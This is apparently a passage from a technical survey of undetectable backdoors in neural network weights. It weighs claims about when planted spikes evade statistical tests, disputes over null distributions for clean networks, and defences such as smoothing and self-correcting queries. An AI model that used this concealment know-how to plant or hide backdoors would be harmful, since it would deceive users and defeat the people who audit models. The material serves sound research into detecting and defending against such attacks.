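The version of the paper circulating in November 2024 still has the uncorrected range. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) in effect correct it in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. They assume hardness only for θ well below k√(log d/t), the level at which the diagonal test starts to work, where t is the number of weight vectors that may carry the spike. This assumption goes slightly beyond the theorem, which proves hardness only up to a level lower by a logarithmic factor. It also fails at k = √d, the upper end of their range, where PCA detects spikes with θ of √(d/t) or more.

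With m proportional to d, the remaining claim is that spikes on k = d^α coordinates are hard to detect if θ shrinks at least as fast as d^(α−½), apart from logarithms. With a million inputs, a million neurons and k = 31, the diagonal test detects 95% of spikes at θ ≈ 0.18, and the exhaustive scan's nominal limit is 0.018. Between these values, none of the simple fast tests is reliable. The theorem does not prove that detection is hard in this range, because with constants set to one it covers only θ below 0.008, where even the scan would fail. As with the images, the evidence for hardness at this size is that the known tests fail.

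A weaker spike is also less useful to the attacker. The spike multiplies a neuron's typical response along v by √(1 + θ), an increase of only 9% at θ = 0.18, and this increase tends to zero as d grows. In the proof sketch by Goldwasser and colleagues, the change the attacker must make to an input grows in proportion to 1/θ. At θ = 0.18, the change would be more than five times as long as the input. A clean layer's average response also grows with the length of its input, so a change that large could alter the output of a network with no spike. The sketch therefore does not show that a spike weak enough to hide gives the attacker a useful backdoor.

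The word "negligible" in the definition causes another difficulty. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad et al., 2026) points out that the advantage in the ReLU result tends to zero but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. This is because the advantage of the sum of squares shrinks only in proportion to θ, which falls like a power of d. At θ = 0.03 and m = d, it is still about 0.9 percentage points, which is useless against a single network. But someone who held 20,000 networks from the same supplier, each with its own secret direction, could add up their sums and see an excess of about three standard deviations. If the advantage were negligible, no feasible number of networks would be enough to do this.

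### What counts as a clean network

All these tests compare the weights with N(0, I), but the weights of a trained network have no known distribution. Training makes them depend on one another and on the data, and different inputs get weights of different sizes. A raised variance or a large eigenvalue may therefore reflect something the network has learned. Eggen and colleagues conclude that comparing the eigenvalues with those of pure noise cannot reveal a planted spike, since no general method can tell it from a learned feature.

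The missing null distribution also makes it harder to prove that a backdoor is undetectable, because the proof has to specify what the backdoored network is indistinguishable from. In 2026, Choudhary and colleagues claimed to prove that the result extends to trained image classifiers, and Eggen and colleagues conjectured that it does. The two groups disagree about whether the proof uses a fair null.

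Choudhary and colleagues construct their null distribution by adding a small amount of Gaussian noise to the weights of one clean trained network. They defend this choice as follows:

- Under a condition on how confidently the original network classifies, every noisy copy gives the same answer as the original on every input.
- Whether a network has a backdoor depends only on its answers, so every noisy copy is clean.
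- A sound detector must therefore accept the noisy copies and reject the backdoored networks. Doing both would solve a sparse PCA problem that they assume to be hard.

In their view, the noisy copies need not resemble anything that ordinary training produces. To show that no detector works, it is enough to give examples of clean and backdoored networks that no efficient detector can tell apart. They describe this as a standard form of argument in cryptography.

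Eggen and colleagues object that this is a strong assumption, because a trained network with added noise is not a naturally occurring set of weights. A user who downloads a classifier wants to know whether it came from honest training, but the theorem compares it with a trained network that has had noise added.

The theorem rules out detectors that are right about every clean network, including the noisy ones. But a platform that screens uploaded models could accept false alarms on networks that honest suppliers never publish. If ordinary trained weights have enough structure to make the added noise noticeable, the platform could reject any network containing such noise without deciding whether it also contains a spike. A defender who has the original network would not need a statistical test, because any difference between the two sets of weights would show that someone had changed them.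 The objection fails if honest suppliers commonly publish weights with similar noise.

The experiments also fit poorly with this null. Choudhary and colleagues report that their backdoored classifiers lose between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy on clean images. If the noisy copies answer every input as the original does, they lose no accuracy, and a defender who knows the original's accuracy could use a test set to tell a backdoored classifier from a noisy copy. For a classifier that is right 94% of the time, 10,000 images measure accuracy with a standard error of about 0.24 points, so even the smallest reported loss is about six times the error. If the noise causes the loss, the noisy copies are not equivalent to the original, and the second step of the argument fails. Either way, the guarantee does not hold at the sizes they tested, although it could hold in the limit of very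 wide networks.

Eggen and colleagues compare the backdoored weights with the unknown distribution of clean trained weights instead of an artificial null, and they conjecture, but do not prove, that no practical test can tell the two apart. In their setting the secret direction is not random, and they assume the defender knows θ and has a good estimate of the direction. If the null were also known, the defender could detect the backdoor by measuring the variance along that direction, so the hardness of sparse PCA does not protect it.

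The backdoor is protected because the defender does not know how large that variance would be in a clean network. More computing time would not provide this information, but clean networks for comparison might. Eggen and colleagues rule out this comparison by assuming that the defender lacks the data, computing power or expertise to train clean networks. They acknowledge that they have no well-defined range of θ in which the conjecture should hold.

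### Defences that need no detection

If a user cannot find out whether a network has a backdoor, they may still be able to make the backdoor harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss several ways to do this.

One defense is to control the random numbers. In the ReLU network, the attacker follows the prescribed procedure except when drawing the weights. A user who supplied the random numbers and received a proof that the supplier had used them would know that the weights came from N(0, I). Such proofs exist in cryptography, but producing one takes considerably more work than training the network. The approach also suits only users who know exactly which procedure they want and lack only the computers to run it.

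Another defense is to train the received network a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but this may fail completely. They prove that anyone can rewrite any network, with one extra layer and a proportionate increase in size, so that it gives the same outputs and gradient descent never changes its weights. It remains open whether the backdoors hidden in random weights can survive further training.

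Their third proposal, smoothing, comes with a theorem. The user adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of an input, many times over, and averages the network's outputs. Let h be the network, with outputs between −1 and 1, and let h̃ be the smoothed version. For any two inputs x and y,

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ)‖x − y‖,

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. A small trigger therefore cannot change the smoothed output by much. This holds for every h, however maliciously someone designed it. The constant e√2 is about 3.8, and a direct calculation of the slope of h̃ improves it to √(2/π), about 0.8.

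Replacing h with h̃ can reduce accuracy. If the true function changes by at most L per unit of distance and inputs are spread evenly over some region, the average error of h̃ is at most that of h plus 2Lσ√d. This second guarantee matters less than the first because a user can measure the accuracy of h̃ directly.

The guarantee is weak for an input the size of a small photograph. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a case where the network's error is ε and L is at most d^(−3/4). Setting σ = εd^(1/4) at most triples the error. With ε = 0.1 and d = 3,072, the output then changes by at most a quarter if the trigger's length is at most 0.05, or 0.23 with the better constant. A trigger that shifts one pixel by one standard deviation in all three colours has a length of 1.7. A larger σ would cover such a trigger but would blur the input more. A variant of the theorem for yes-or-no inputs counts how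 many entries differ, which suits a sparse trigger better than distance does.

The user must also guess how long the trigger is, and an attacker who knows σ can choose a longer one. The number of network evaluations per input does not depend on d but can still be high. By the standard bound, estimating h̃(x) to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 740.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, identify a more basic weakness. An attacker who wants the wrong answer on one input can make the network wrong throughout that input's neighbourhood. Averaging over the neighbourhood then gives a stable wrong answer, and overall accuracy hardly changes because ordinary inputs almost never fall there.

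Their alternative is to query the network far from the input in question. The idea comes from the theory of self-correcting programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but errs on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, one picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. The chance that any of the three steps fails is at most 45%, so repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The program never receives x and y together, so an error that occurs only on that pair doesn't affect the result.

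For networks, the defender queries random points that are related so that their answers together determine the answer for the input of interest. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary input, so if the attacker had corrupted many such points, the network would fail an ordinary accuracy test. A few answers may still be wrong by an enormous amount, so in one of their methods Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues take the median of each small batch of answers and then average the medians. The usual order, averaging each batch and then taking the median of the averages, fails when most batches contain a corrupted answer.

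They define success without reference to detection. The repaired network must be essentially the same as one drawn from a fixed distribution of clean networks, whether or not the original had a backdoor. All their methods need only the network's answers, so they would work just as well against a spike that no test could find in the weights. They place no conditions on the network that they could not check directly, but they do restrict the true function that it is supposed to compute:

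- If the truth is close to a linear function or a polynomial, they can correct the answer for any single input with high probability.
- If the inputs are yes-or-no values and the truth is close to a function dominated by a few simple patterns, they can produce an entire clean network. This class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that no method can work for every distribution of data, so some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. The repair must also take fewer resources than training a new network, or the user could train one instead. No one has shown that recognising a bird in a photograph is close to a linear or low-degree function of the pixels. Goldwasser and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.
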